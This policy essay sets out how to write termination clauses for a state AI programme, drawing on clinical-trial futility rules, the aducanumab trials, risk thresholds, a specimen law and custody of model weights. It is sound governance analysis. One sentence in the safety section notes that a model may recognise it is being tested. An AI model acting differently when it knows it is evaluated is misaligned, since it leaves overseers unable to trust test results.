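Repeated reviews can make a viable public programme look like a failure. In the worked example, a viable programme has a 30 per cent chance of missing any one milestone, but a 76 per cent chance of missing at least one of four. If a ministry stops programmes at the first miss, adding reviews makes the rule much stricter even though the pass mark stays the same.

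Many trials use O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, which require very strong evidence at early analyses and close to the usual amount at the end. For example, the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a trial of a treatment meant to prevent premature births, with one interim analysis halfway through. At that point, a difference between the groups counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than about three times in 1,000. At the end, the threshold is about five times in 100.

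A trial can apply the same idea to disappointing results. *A randomized control trial to compare mortality* compared two kinds of blood transfusion for cancer patients in Uganda and measured the difference between the groups in standard errors, a unit based on how much results typically vary by chance.

| Share of the data available | Stop as futile | Continue | Stop because the difference is clear |
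|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 2.96 | Above 2.96 |
| 75% | Below 1.29 | 1.29 to 2.36 | Above 2.36 |

A public programme could tighten its threshold in the same way, so that only a terrible result would stop it in the first year but a mediocre one would be enough by the fourth. Manso's case for tolerating early failure supports this approach.

A trial is futile if it is very unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. Statisticians often measure futility by conditional power, the chance of final success given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. That chance can depend heavily on the assumption. Suppose a drug must help at least 60 of 100 patients for its trial to succeed. Its developers expected it to help 70 per cent, but it has helped 25 of the first 50, so it must now help at least 35 of the other 50. The chance of that is 57 per cent if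 the developers' estimate is right, but 0.3 per cent if the drug goes on helping half of the patients.

Many futility decisions are easy. *A Phase 2 clinical trial of PF-05212377 (SAM-760)* reports an Alzheimer's drug trial that stopped after 163 of a planned 342 patients had completed 12 weeks of treatment, when the predicted chance of success was below 1 per cent.

### Aducanumab

The futility decision on another Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, was much harder. In 2015 the American company Biogen began two trials of it, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients between them. The trials had the same design, so Biogen's statisticians expected similar results. They planned to calculate each trial's conditional power halfway through, assuming that the remaining patients in both would respond like the average patient in the two trials combined. A trial could count as futile if its conditional power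 was below 20 per cent.

*Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes how Biogen came to stop two trials of the drug, EMERGE and ENGAGE. At the halfway point, patients on the high dose in EMERGE were declining 18 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, while in ENGAGE they were doing 15 per cent worse. Conditional power was 12 per cent for EMERGE and zero for ENGAGE. The monitoring committee recommended stopping both trials, and Biogen accepted. It announced the decision on 21 March 2019, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

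Biogen then analysed the data that had come in before the announcement. The high-dose group in EMERGE had declined 22 per cent more slowly than the placebo group, a statistically significant difference, while ENGAGE still showed no benefit. In October 2019 the company said it would apply for approval. When statisticians recalculated conditional power using each trial's own results, it rose to 59 per cent for EMERGE but stayed at zero for ENGAGE.

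The rule for stopping Biogen's two aducanumab trials relied on the assumptions that the drug would work equally well in both and that its effect would stay constant over time. During the trials, Biogen changed the dosing so that more patients could reach the highest dose, which affected more people in EMERGE than in the other trial. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) points out that nobody revisited the assumptions after these changes. A ministry that redesigns its AI programme halfway through should check whether the old threshold still makes sense.

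Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how often a 20 per cent threshold would wrongly flag a trial of a drug that works as well as its developers hoped.

| Situation | Chance of wrongly reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| One trial, judged on its own results | 9.2% |
| Two trials, judged on combined results, drug works in both | 4.6% |
| Two trials, judged on combined results, drug works in only one | 17% for the trial where it works |

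Combining trial results is efficient when the trials are alike, but dangerous otherwise. A ministry that judged two AI teams by their average would run the same risk.

In June 2019, the FDA told Biogen that it would have been better not to declare the trials of aducanumab futile. FDA staff later disagreed about the drug. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* quotes a clinical reviewer who found some of the results from one trial, EMERGE, "exceptionally persuasive", while the statistical review raised concerns about the study's design and data. An outside advisory committee overwhelmingly opposed approval in November 2020. The FDA still approved aducanumab in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but required another trial to confirm that patients benefited.

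Few patients received Aduhelm. Several large hospital systems declined to offer it, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to people in approved studies. Biogen (2024) then announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, saying the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Patients with a prescription could continue until 1 November 2024, according to BrightFocus' *Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued* (2024).

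It is still unclear whether the 2019 decision was a wrongful stop. The benefit in EMERGE was 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, which Heidebrink and Paulson note is less than the smallest possible change in one patient's score. In April 2026 a Cochrane review of 17 trials, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, concluded that drugs of this kind had a trivial effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months.

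Researchers objected that the review had mixed successful drugs with failed ones. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that only two of the 17 trials tested drugs now in use. Their objection is a better defence of those two drugs than of aducanumab.

The main loss from stopping early was probably a clear answer about whether the drug worked, rather than a good drug for patients. Recruitment had ended in July 2018 and each patient's main assessment came after 18 months, so the last results were due around January 2020, only ten months after the announcement. Stopping also saved limited money, because setup and recruitment are expensive parts of a trial and both were already complete.

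Gallo and Roychoudhury still defend futility rules, and recommend cautious thresholds that serve as warnings, so that a committee can let a trial continue, perhaps only until a later look, if the data are puzzling. That is good advice for a committee with no stake in the drug. But in a public programme, a warning that the sponsor may ignore is much like the waivers that have kept American weapons programmes going. The independent reviewer should therefore decide whether to allow one more look, and should have to name the date.

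### A programme that happens only once

Statisticians can work out a trial's error rates because hundreds of patients provide comparable results and the placebo group shows what happens without the drug. A national AI programme has a handful of milestones and no control group. The figures of 30 and 80 per cent in the worked example would have to come from expert guesses or from earlier programmes, which all differ from the new one. Unlike patients in a blinded trial, managers also know what the test is and want to pass it.

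Drug companies and regulators see many trials, so they can gradually learn whether their rules are too strict. A government with one AGI project can't learn this way, because if it stops the project, it may never find out whether the project would have succeeded. The National Ignition Facility reached its goal ten years late, and nobody would know that it could if the government had stopped paying for it.

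Wrongly stopping a programme also has different consequences. When Biogen stopped its trials, other companies were testing similar drugs, and the FDA gave one of them, lecanemab, full approval in 2023. A country with a single AI programme has no other team ready to continue the work. But the value of success can fall quickly in AI. If a company released a similar model and this reduced the value of the programme's result to €5 billion, the break-even chance would double to 30 per cent and one miss would be enough to justify stopping.

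Since the inputs are guesses, a ministry should look for a threshold that gives the same answer for any reasonable guess. Suppose its experts' starting estimates range from 30 to 50 per cent. After one miss, those at 30 per cent would stop the programme and those at 50 per cent would continue. After two independent misses they would all stop it, so the ministry doesn't have to decide whose estimate was right.

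### When the possible loss is enormous

Safety criteria need a separate calculation. Suppose continuing a programme is worth €2 billion, but the programme might cause a catastrophe costing €1,000 billion. A one in 500 chance of the catastrophe cancels the whole benefit, and any higher chance justifies stopping. Failing to stop a programme that would cause the catastrophe costs about 500 times as much as stopping a harmless one, so most of the programmes that a good safety criterion stops would have done no harm.

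Suppose one programme in 2,000 would cause the catastrophe. A warning sign appears in 90 per cent of those programmes and in 10 per cent of the safe ones. A programme that shows the sign has about a 0.45 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. The ministry should stop such a programme, even though more than 99 per cent of these warnings are false alarms.

A pause costs less than a termination, so it needs even less evidence. A €100 million pause that gives engineers enough time to find and remove any danger is worthwhile even if the chance of danger is only 0.01 per cent. The FDA advises that committees should usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and it allows them to suspend a trial while they resolve a doubt. It also warns that checking the data repeatedly can produce false alarms about harm.

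Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year, is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

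Aircraft engineers can build such estimates from the failure rates of parts and from millions of past flights. An AI programme that relied on testing alone would need about 1,500 independent, realistic trials without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below 0.2 per cent. No government can run its programme 1,500 times, and even small trials are less realistic if the model recognises that it is being tested.

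Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for such decisions. They recommend that developers set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

An invented example shows how to turn a limit on total risk into a capability threshold. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a terrorist group gets access to a model and a 20 per cent chance that a group with access tries to build a weapon. To keep the total risk below 0.2 per cent, the group's chance of success must stay below 10 per cent, so the capability threshold is the point at which the model would raise that chance to 10 per cent. But if each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.007 to 5.4 per cent. The calculation is therefore more useful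 for finding which safeguard matters most than for proving that the programme is safe enough.

When experts disagree, the way a board combines their estimates can decide the outcome. If nine experts put the risk at 0.01 per cent and one at 5 per cent, the median is 0.01 per cent and the average is about 0.5 per cent. With a threshold between the two, the programme continues if the board uses the median and stops if it uses the average. The board should use the average to calculate expected loss if it trusts all ten experts equally. But averaging also lets one alarmist stop any programme, so the board should require each expert to explain how the catastrophe would happen and let the others respond. It should choose how to combine the estimates before it sees them.

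The choice of baseline also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many developers measure only the risk they add to a baseline, and that their baselines differ. Suppose a programme has a 0.3 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, but a rival would create a 0.2 per cent chance if the programme stopped. Stopping would remove only 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is not enough to justify stopping on these figures. If every developer reasons this way, each can conclude that its contribution is too small to matter while the total risk stays high.

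If nobody can produce a defensible estimate, the programme should continue only with work whose worst outcome is clearly limited.

A break-even calculation also lets the sponsor raise the acceptable risk by promising larger benefits, a problem that better estimates would not fix. If the ministry says that AGI would be worth €500 billion, the break-even chance of a €1,000 billion catastrophe rises to 50 per cent. Hardly anyone would accept that, least of all the people who would bear the loss without sharing the gain. A safety criterion for a state programme needs a ceiling like aviation's, which does not rise when a flight is more profitable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set such limits, but when the government is the developer, the legislature should set them.

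## What should the termination clause say?

A hypothetical government plans to spend €5 billion over six years on a general-purpose AI model for its hospitals, courts and tax offices. It expects to stay behind the leading companies, but wants a model that no foreign supplier can withdraw. The government would put the clause below into the programme's founding law before making the first large payment. The figures are illustrative.

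> 1. Parliament funds the programme in four stages. By 30 September in the last year of each of the first three stages, the Reviewer publishes a finding on whether the programme meets a kill criterion. If it meets none, the next stage's money becomes available on 1 January. If it meets one, that money returns to the treasury and the programme ends, unless Parliament has granted a waiver. In the meantime the programme signs no contract above €5 million. If a finding is late, the programme keeps its current monthly budget for at most 90 days and then ends.
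>
> 2. The programme meets a progress criterion if its expected total cost exceeds €6 billion. From the second finding, it also meets one if its best model fails both of these tests in one finding, or the same test in two findings running: (a) the model matches the best model on general release 18 months earlier; (b) at least 40 per cent of trial users, who do not know which model is which, prefer it to the best alternative at a similar price.
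>
> 3. If the programme meets a safety criterion in the annex, it pauses immediately. If the safety regulator does not clear it to resume within 12 months, it ends.
>
> 4. Parliament appoints the Reviewer and fixes its budget in advance for all findings. The programme has 21 days to reply to a draft, and the Reviewer publishes the reply with the finding.
>
> 5. Parliament may waive a progress criterion once, in a separate recorded vote on a motion from the finance minister. The motion gives reasons and names the projects that will lose money. The waiver lasts at most nine months, at the current monthly budget, and changes no threshold. The Reviewer publishes a new finding before it expires. Nobody may waive a safety criterion.
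>
> 6. A notice ending the programme names any criterion the programme met. If there is none, the notice states that Parliament has chosen to spend the money elsewhere and that this is not a judgement on the programme's work.
>
> 7. When the programme ends, the treasury releases the closure fund and an independent custodian takes charge of all model weights.
>
> 8. A programme with largely the same purpose, staff or equipment may start only under a new law, after the Reviewer has found that the cause of the stop no longer applies.

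| Stage | Period | Money | Finding due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | €400 million | September 2027 |
| 2 | 2028 | €800 million | September 2028 |
| 3 | 2029–30 | €1.5 billion | September 2030 |
| 4 | 2031–32 | €2 billion | None, as the programme ends in December 2032 |
| Closure fund | Set aside at the start | €300 million | |

### Money and measurement

A programme that passes its review continues without a new vote, and Parliament has to act only if it wants to continue one that fails. Texas's medical board nearly expired because a politician could hold up its renewal. Under this clause, nobody could end a successful programme that way.

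The first finding can stop the programme only for cost, because exploratory work needs some time. By the second finding, the programme has spent at most 24 per cent of its money. From then on, the rule allows for a viable programme failing a test through bad luck. Suppose a viable programme fails each test 20 per cent of the time and an unviable one 70 per cent, and that the results are independent. Over the second and third findings, the rule would stop 13 per cent of viable programmes and 83 per cent of unviable ones. Stopping at the first failure of either test would catch 99 per cent of unviable programmes, but would also stop 59 per cent of viable ones.

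The freeze on large contracts copies the Nunn-McCurdy Act. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not commit money to a major contract after a critical breach until Congress receives the Secretary of Defense's certification. Without a freeze, managers could spend the autumn signing contracts that make the programme harder to end.

Findings a year or two apart leave long gaps. To address this, *Baselines and cost controls*, the NASA law in the U.S. Code, requires one named person in each major programme to report immediately when the programme is likely to cross the law's reporting thresholds for cost or delay. The specimen should add a similar duty. But that person runs the programme and may be slow to notice bad news, so other staff need a way to report directly to the Reviewer.

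The Reviewer would get €150 million over the six years, on top of the €5 billion. A government could save money with a smaller office, but then the programme would have to run most of the tests itself.

### The waiver

The specimen clause gives the waiver to Parliament, whereas the Nunn-McCurdy Act leaves it with the sponsor. The finance minister, who has to find the money, must propose the motion. The government controls the majority in most parliamentary systems, so this adds more publicity than independence. A hearing chaired by the opposition would help a little.

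The reasons given for a waiver can also be empty. Wording that the Federation of American Scientists drafted for political review of American research grants would solve part of this problem. It would require an official who blocks a grant to name the published criterion the grant failed and the facts behind that judgement, and a general reference to the President's priorities would not be enough. The same rule could apply to waivers, so that "national importance" alone would not count as a reason.

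One certification in the Nunn-McCurdy Act is worth copying. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary must certify that no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost. An AI programme has a weak case for more money if its managers cannot certify the same about models available for licence.

The waiver also keeps the programme from growing. If Parliament grants one at the end of stage 2, the programme receives up to €600 million over nine months instead of starting a €1.5 billion stage. The waiver leaves the old thresholds in place, whereas NASA's law requires a new baseline within 90 days of Congress authorising a programme to continue.

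Safety criteria have no waiver because an exception for important work can cover much of the work the rule was meant to stop, as it did in the American pause on pathogen research. This government would lose little by pausing because it is not in the lead, though a government at the frontier might want an exception in case of a dangerous rival.

### Ending for cause and ending by choice

American contract law usefully distinguishes termination for default from termination for convenience. If a contractor fails to deliver, the government can terminate for default and charge it the extra cost of a replacement. If the government changes its mind, it can terminate for convenience, but it must then pay for the work done and for winding up, though not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. When a court finds that the contractor was not in default, it normally treats the termination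 as one for convenience, and the government owes those payments.

*OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* explains that the White House budget office's proposed rule on grants deliberately follows termination for convenience. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), 41 other agencies joined the proposal. Agencies have been ending grants without the rule. Stone (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants*, reports that the Education Department ended more than $2 billion of grants in progress in 2025, and that courts often objected.

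Congress has blocked OMB's grantmaking rule until 11 December. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues for making the block permanent, because officials could use the power to punish political opponents. In mid-November, Congress still had to decide whether to continue the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026).

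If a government can openly end a programme without finding fault with it, ministers have less reason to invent a technical failure. They may still prefer to claim one, since that shifts the blame to the researchers. Under the specimen, only the Reviewer can rule that a programme has failed, and the closure fund pays for an orderly end whether or not it has.

The right of reply protects both the programme and the Reviewer from errors, because the Reviewer can correct them before publication. A court should be able to check that the Reviewer followed the clause, but not replace the Reviewer's technical judgement with its own.

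A hostile executive can also stop a programme without formally ending it. An American president can ask Congress to cancel funding and withhold it while Congress considers the request. In a "pocket rescission", the president makes the request so late in the budget year that the funding expires while it is still being withheld. Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reports that the August budget deal left out limits on this practice.

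The specimen has a similar weakness, because a minister could withhold the Reviewer's funding until the 90 days had passed. The law should therefore pause the 90-day period whenever the executive withholds money from the Reviewer or the programme.

### Secret programmes

Secrecy doesn't prevent a government from setting numerical triggers. The U.S. Code's *Reports on the acquisition of major systems* sets a critical threshold of 25 per cent cost growth for American intelligence agencies' major systems. Some nuclear weapons projects have a threshold of 25 per cent above the cost baseline, or 50 per cent for each warhead. The U.S. Code requires officials to decide whether to end or continue such a project within 90 days of reporting the breach.

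Deciding who may see the result is harder. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, dropped his questions about the Manhattan Project's secret factories because the Secretary of War asked him to. Almost nobody in Congress knew enough about the project to ask whether it should continue.

For a classified AI programme, the full finding could go to the safety regulator and to a parliamentary committee with security clearance and opposition members. The public would learn whether the programme had met a criterion, whether the criterion concerned progress or safety, and what Parliament had decided. Rivals would learn something even from this. News that a military model is more than 18 months behind might encourage an enemy, so the government could delay publishing the test scores by a year. It should not be able to delay the verdict, because it would face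 almost no political consequences for a secret waiver.

Parliament's vote on a waiver is awkward if most members cannot read the reasons. They could read the finding in a secure room and debate it in closed session, as legislatures do with some intelligence matters. A small committee could decide faster, but its members would depend on the programme for most of their information.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* offers a partial model for resolving disputes about access, using a neutral auditor whom both sides accept. It also keeps the review body's deliberations under legal privilege. This may encourage frank discussion in a company, but in a termination review it could hide evidence that officials had pressured the Reviewer.

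### What a stop requires

The closure fund might cover a year's pay for 900 staff (€108 million), ending contracts (€120 million), custody and safety research (€50 million) and a reserve (€22 million). Without the fund, a minister might continue a bad programme because closing it would require new money that year. Most of these costs arise even if the programme succeeds, since it ends in 2032 anyway, so they are a poor reason to continue. The treasury should hold the fund, because the programme's managers would be tempted to spend it on a rescue attempt.

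Long contracts can make it pointless to stop a programme. Suppose a supplier offers computers for three years at €600 million if the government cannot cancel, or at €250 million a year if it can. The fixed contract is cheaper if the programme runs for all three years, but if the chance of a stop after the first year is above 30 per cent, the flexible one is cheaper on average. Managers who fear a stop still have a reason to choose the fixed contract, because once it is signed, continuing seems to add almost nothing to the bill. The law should require contracts to end with each stage or to have a cancellation charge that the closure fund can pay.

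**Model weights.** A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so closing the data centre doesn't remove the danger. Two closed weapons programmes show what custody involves.

After ending the American biological weapons programme, President Nixon converted part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite an order to destroy such stocks. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, destroyed the designs and kept the uranium under guard. International inspectors later checked its records. In 2007 armed men broke into the storage site but did not reach the uranium.

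A government should count every copy of the weights before a stop, and an outside body should check the count. After a stop for poor progress, the weights may be harmless, in which case the government can publish or sell them. After a safety stop, the custodian could keep one encrypted copy offline, with the key split between three institutions so that opening the copy requires two of them. Investigators may need that copy to learn what went wrong. Everyone else would delete their copies within 30 days, and the custodian would delete the last one after five years unless the regulator published a reason to keep it.

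No inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy of the model's weights, which are easier to hide than uranium. The staff would also still remember how they built the model.

The termination clause could guarantee staff a year's salary if the programme is shut down. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments and Japan paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research. A survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005, found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and that those with Western grants were less willing. AI researchers have more and better-paid alternatives, so a year's salary may not keep many of them from joining a less careful developer. It would at least make them less afraid to report that their own project had failed.

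Safety researchers should keep their posts for two years after the programme ends and publish what they can, since a programme that ends because of a danger has probably produced findings that others need. The founding law should also specify who gets the computers, such as universities and hospitals. After a safety stop, the new users should have to wait at least a year before training a larger general model on them, because otherwise the programme could continue under another name.

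The test for a restart should match the cause of the stop. If spies stole a programme's model weights, the programme should show that it has fixed its security, and a higher benchmark score should not count in its favour. A programme that fell behind should show a new method or a new need. Either way, the law authorising the restart would set a new budget, and money spent before the stop would not count as a reason to restart.

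### What the law can and cannot bind

A later parliament can repeal the whole clause. Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, quotes the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not."

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that the rule has no good justification and that legislatures should be able to bind their successors, though this is not the law. A government with that power can make promises that others believe. The paper's example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds rule. Posner and Vermeule admit that a later legislature could try to evade it, for instance by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area", but they think judges can recognise such tricks.

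Britain's experience suggests that a simple majority can easily get around a supermajority requirement. A 2011 law required two-thirds of the House of Commons to agree to most early elections. On 28 October 2019 the government sought an early election but fell short of two-thirds. The next day the Commons passed a bill to hold one, which needed only a simple majority.

A legislature can bind ministers more firmly than it can bind itself. British ministers, for example, cannot dissolve the research agency ARIA by regulation until 2032, though Parliament could abolish it at any time. A restriction like this can also protect a failing programme, so it should always include an exception that lets ministers close the programme if it meets its kill criteria.

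American law also rules out a clause under which an AI programme ends when one chamber of Congress, or a committee, votes against it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President. The case arose after an immigration judge allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to overturn that decision, as a statute permitted.

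Congress has nevertheless enacted almost 1,000 more of these "legislative vetoes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). Agencies may comply because they need the same committees' goodwill at budget time. But courts usually strike out the veto and leave the rest of the law in force, so a department's programme could continue without the check. The law could prevent this by stating that the department's authority ends if a court strikes out the veto.

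Postell (2026) argues that the Court should reverse *Chadha* if it will not otherwise limit the powers Congress can give agencies. Because of *Chadha*, Congress lost, for example, the power to end a national emergency without the President's agreement, according to POGO's *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha*.

The default determines how many votes it takes to end a programme. If the programme continues unless Congress disapproves, ending it over a president's veto takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. If it ends unless Congress approves, 218 representatives or 51 senators can end it by voting no. These counts assume that every member votes. Critics say some approval requirements amount to a one-chamber veto. A termination clause is probably safer, because Congress would only be declining to extend money or authority that it had granted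 for a limited time.

An American version would also need a different Reviewer. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of GAO, who answers to Congress, could not decide on automatic budget cuts. GAO could therefore advise on the AI programme but probably could not release or stop its money. It might be able to trigger a short pause. Two appeals courts upheld a law that pauses a government contract while GAO considers a losing bidder's complaint, partly because the pause was limited and the agency could sometimes override it. A third court struck down a different delay arrangement, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

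If the Reviewer sits inside the executive branch, a president could dismiss them before they publish bad news. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which puts protections against dismissal at other agencies in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

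The default in the specimen makes this less useful, because a programme without a finding ends after 90 days. The president could still appoint a friendlier Reviewer. To prevent that, Congress could create a board of five members, no more than three from one party, and require four votes to clear the programme. But a president who disliked the programme could then end it by emptying the board. No arrangement protects equally well against a president who wants to save a programme and one who wants to end it.

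Rules set in advance can still make a change of mind more visible and harder to carry out. Posner and Vermeule describe the base closure process as weak entrenchment, because a majority could always repeal it, but only with more effort. They say the same of the Gramm-Rudman law of 1985, which set falling limits on the budget deficit and threatened automatic cuts. That law also shows how such rules can fail, since Congress relaxed the limits in 1987 and replaced them in 1990, when the cuts would have been severe.

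### Three cases

**Sentinel.** The missile's cost has grown by at least 37 per cent on every published estimate, well above the specimen's 20 per cent limit. The Secretary of Defense could not have certified the programme alone, so Congress would have had to pass a waiver, and almost certainly would have.

Under the specimen clause, a waiver granted in July 2024 would have expired in April 2025, but the Air Force was still restructuring Sentinel in December 2026. With the original threshold still in place, Sentinel would have failed again, and Congress would probably have exempted it from the law. The clause cannot stop a programme that a government considers essential, so it would only have forced Congress to vote on the higher cost.

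The VIPER lunar rover would also have met the cost criterion, because its cost grew by 41 per cent. A good finding would have recorded that the rover was nearly ready but its lander was not. Congress might have granted nine months, but the lander would still have been late, and the mission would have ended in 2025. The closure plan would have stored the rover and made a restart depend on reliable transport. That would have been better than the year in which NASA had announced the cancellation but not carried it out.

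But NASA revived the mission later in 2025 with an ordinary contract, whereas the specimen clause would have required a new law. Congress might not have found time to pass one, and a working rover could have stayed in storage, so the specimen does worse here than NASA's looser rule. A quicker way to restart a programme would help when the Reviewer finds that the cause of failure lay outside it, though every failing programme would then try to blame a supplier.

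After the teams in South Korea's project missed the 95 per cent target, the science ministry described the project's purpose differently. Under the specimen clause, the target would have been part of the law, and the ministry could not have replaced it with a vaguer one. If the models had failed the tests, funding for the next stage would have lapsed unless the National Assembly voted for a waiver.

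It is uncertain whether they would have failed, because the published scores show how many points the models were behind the leader, but not how many months. The specimen also fails to cover a successor requested before the original programme ends, because paragraph 8 applies only afterwards. The government asked for a second, much larger programme while the first was still running. Parliament could close this gap by refusing to consider money for a successor until the Reviewer had published a finding on the original. The Assembly might still have approved the 4.6 trillion won, but its members would have had that finding when they voted.
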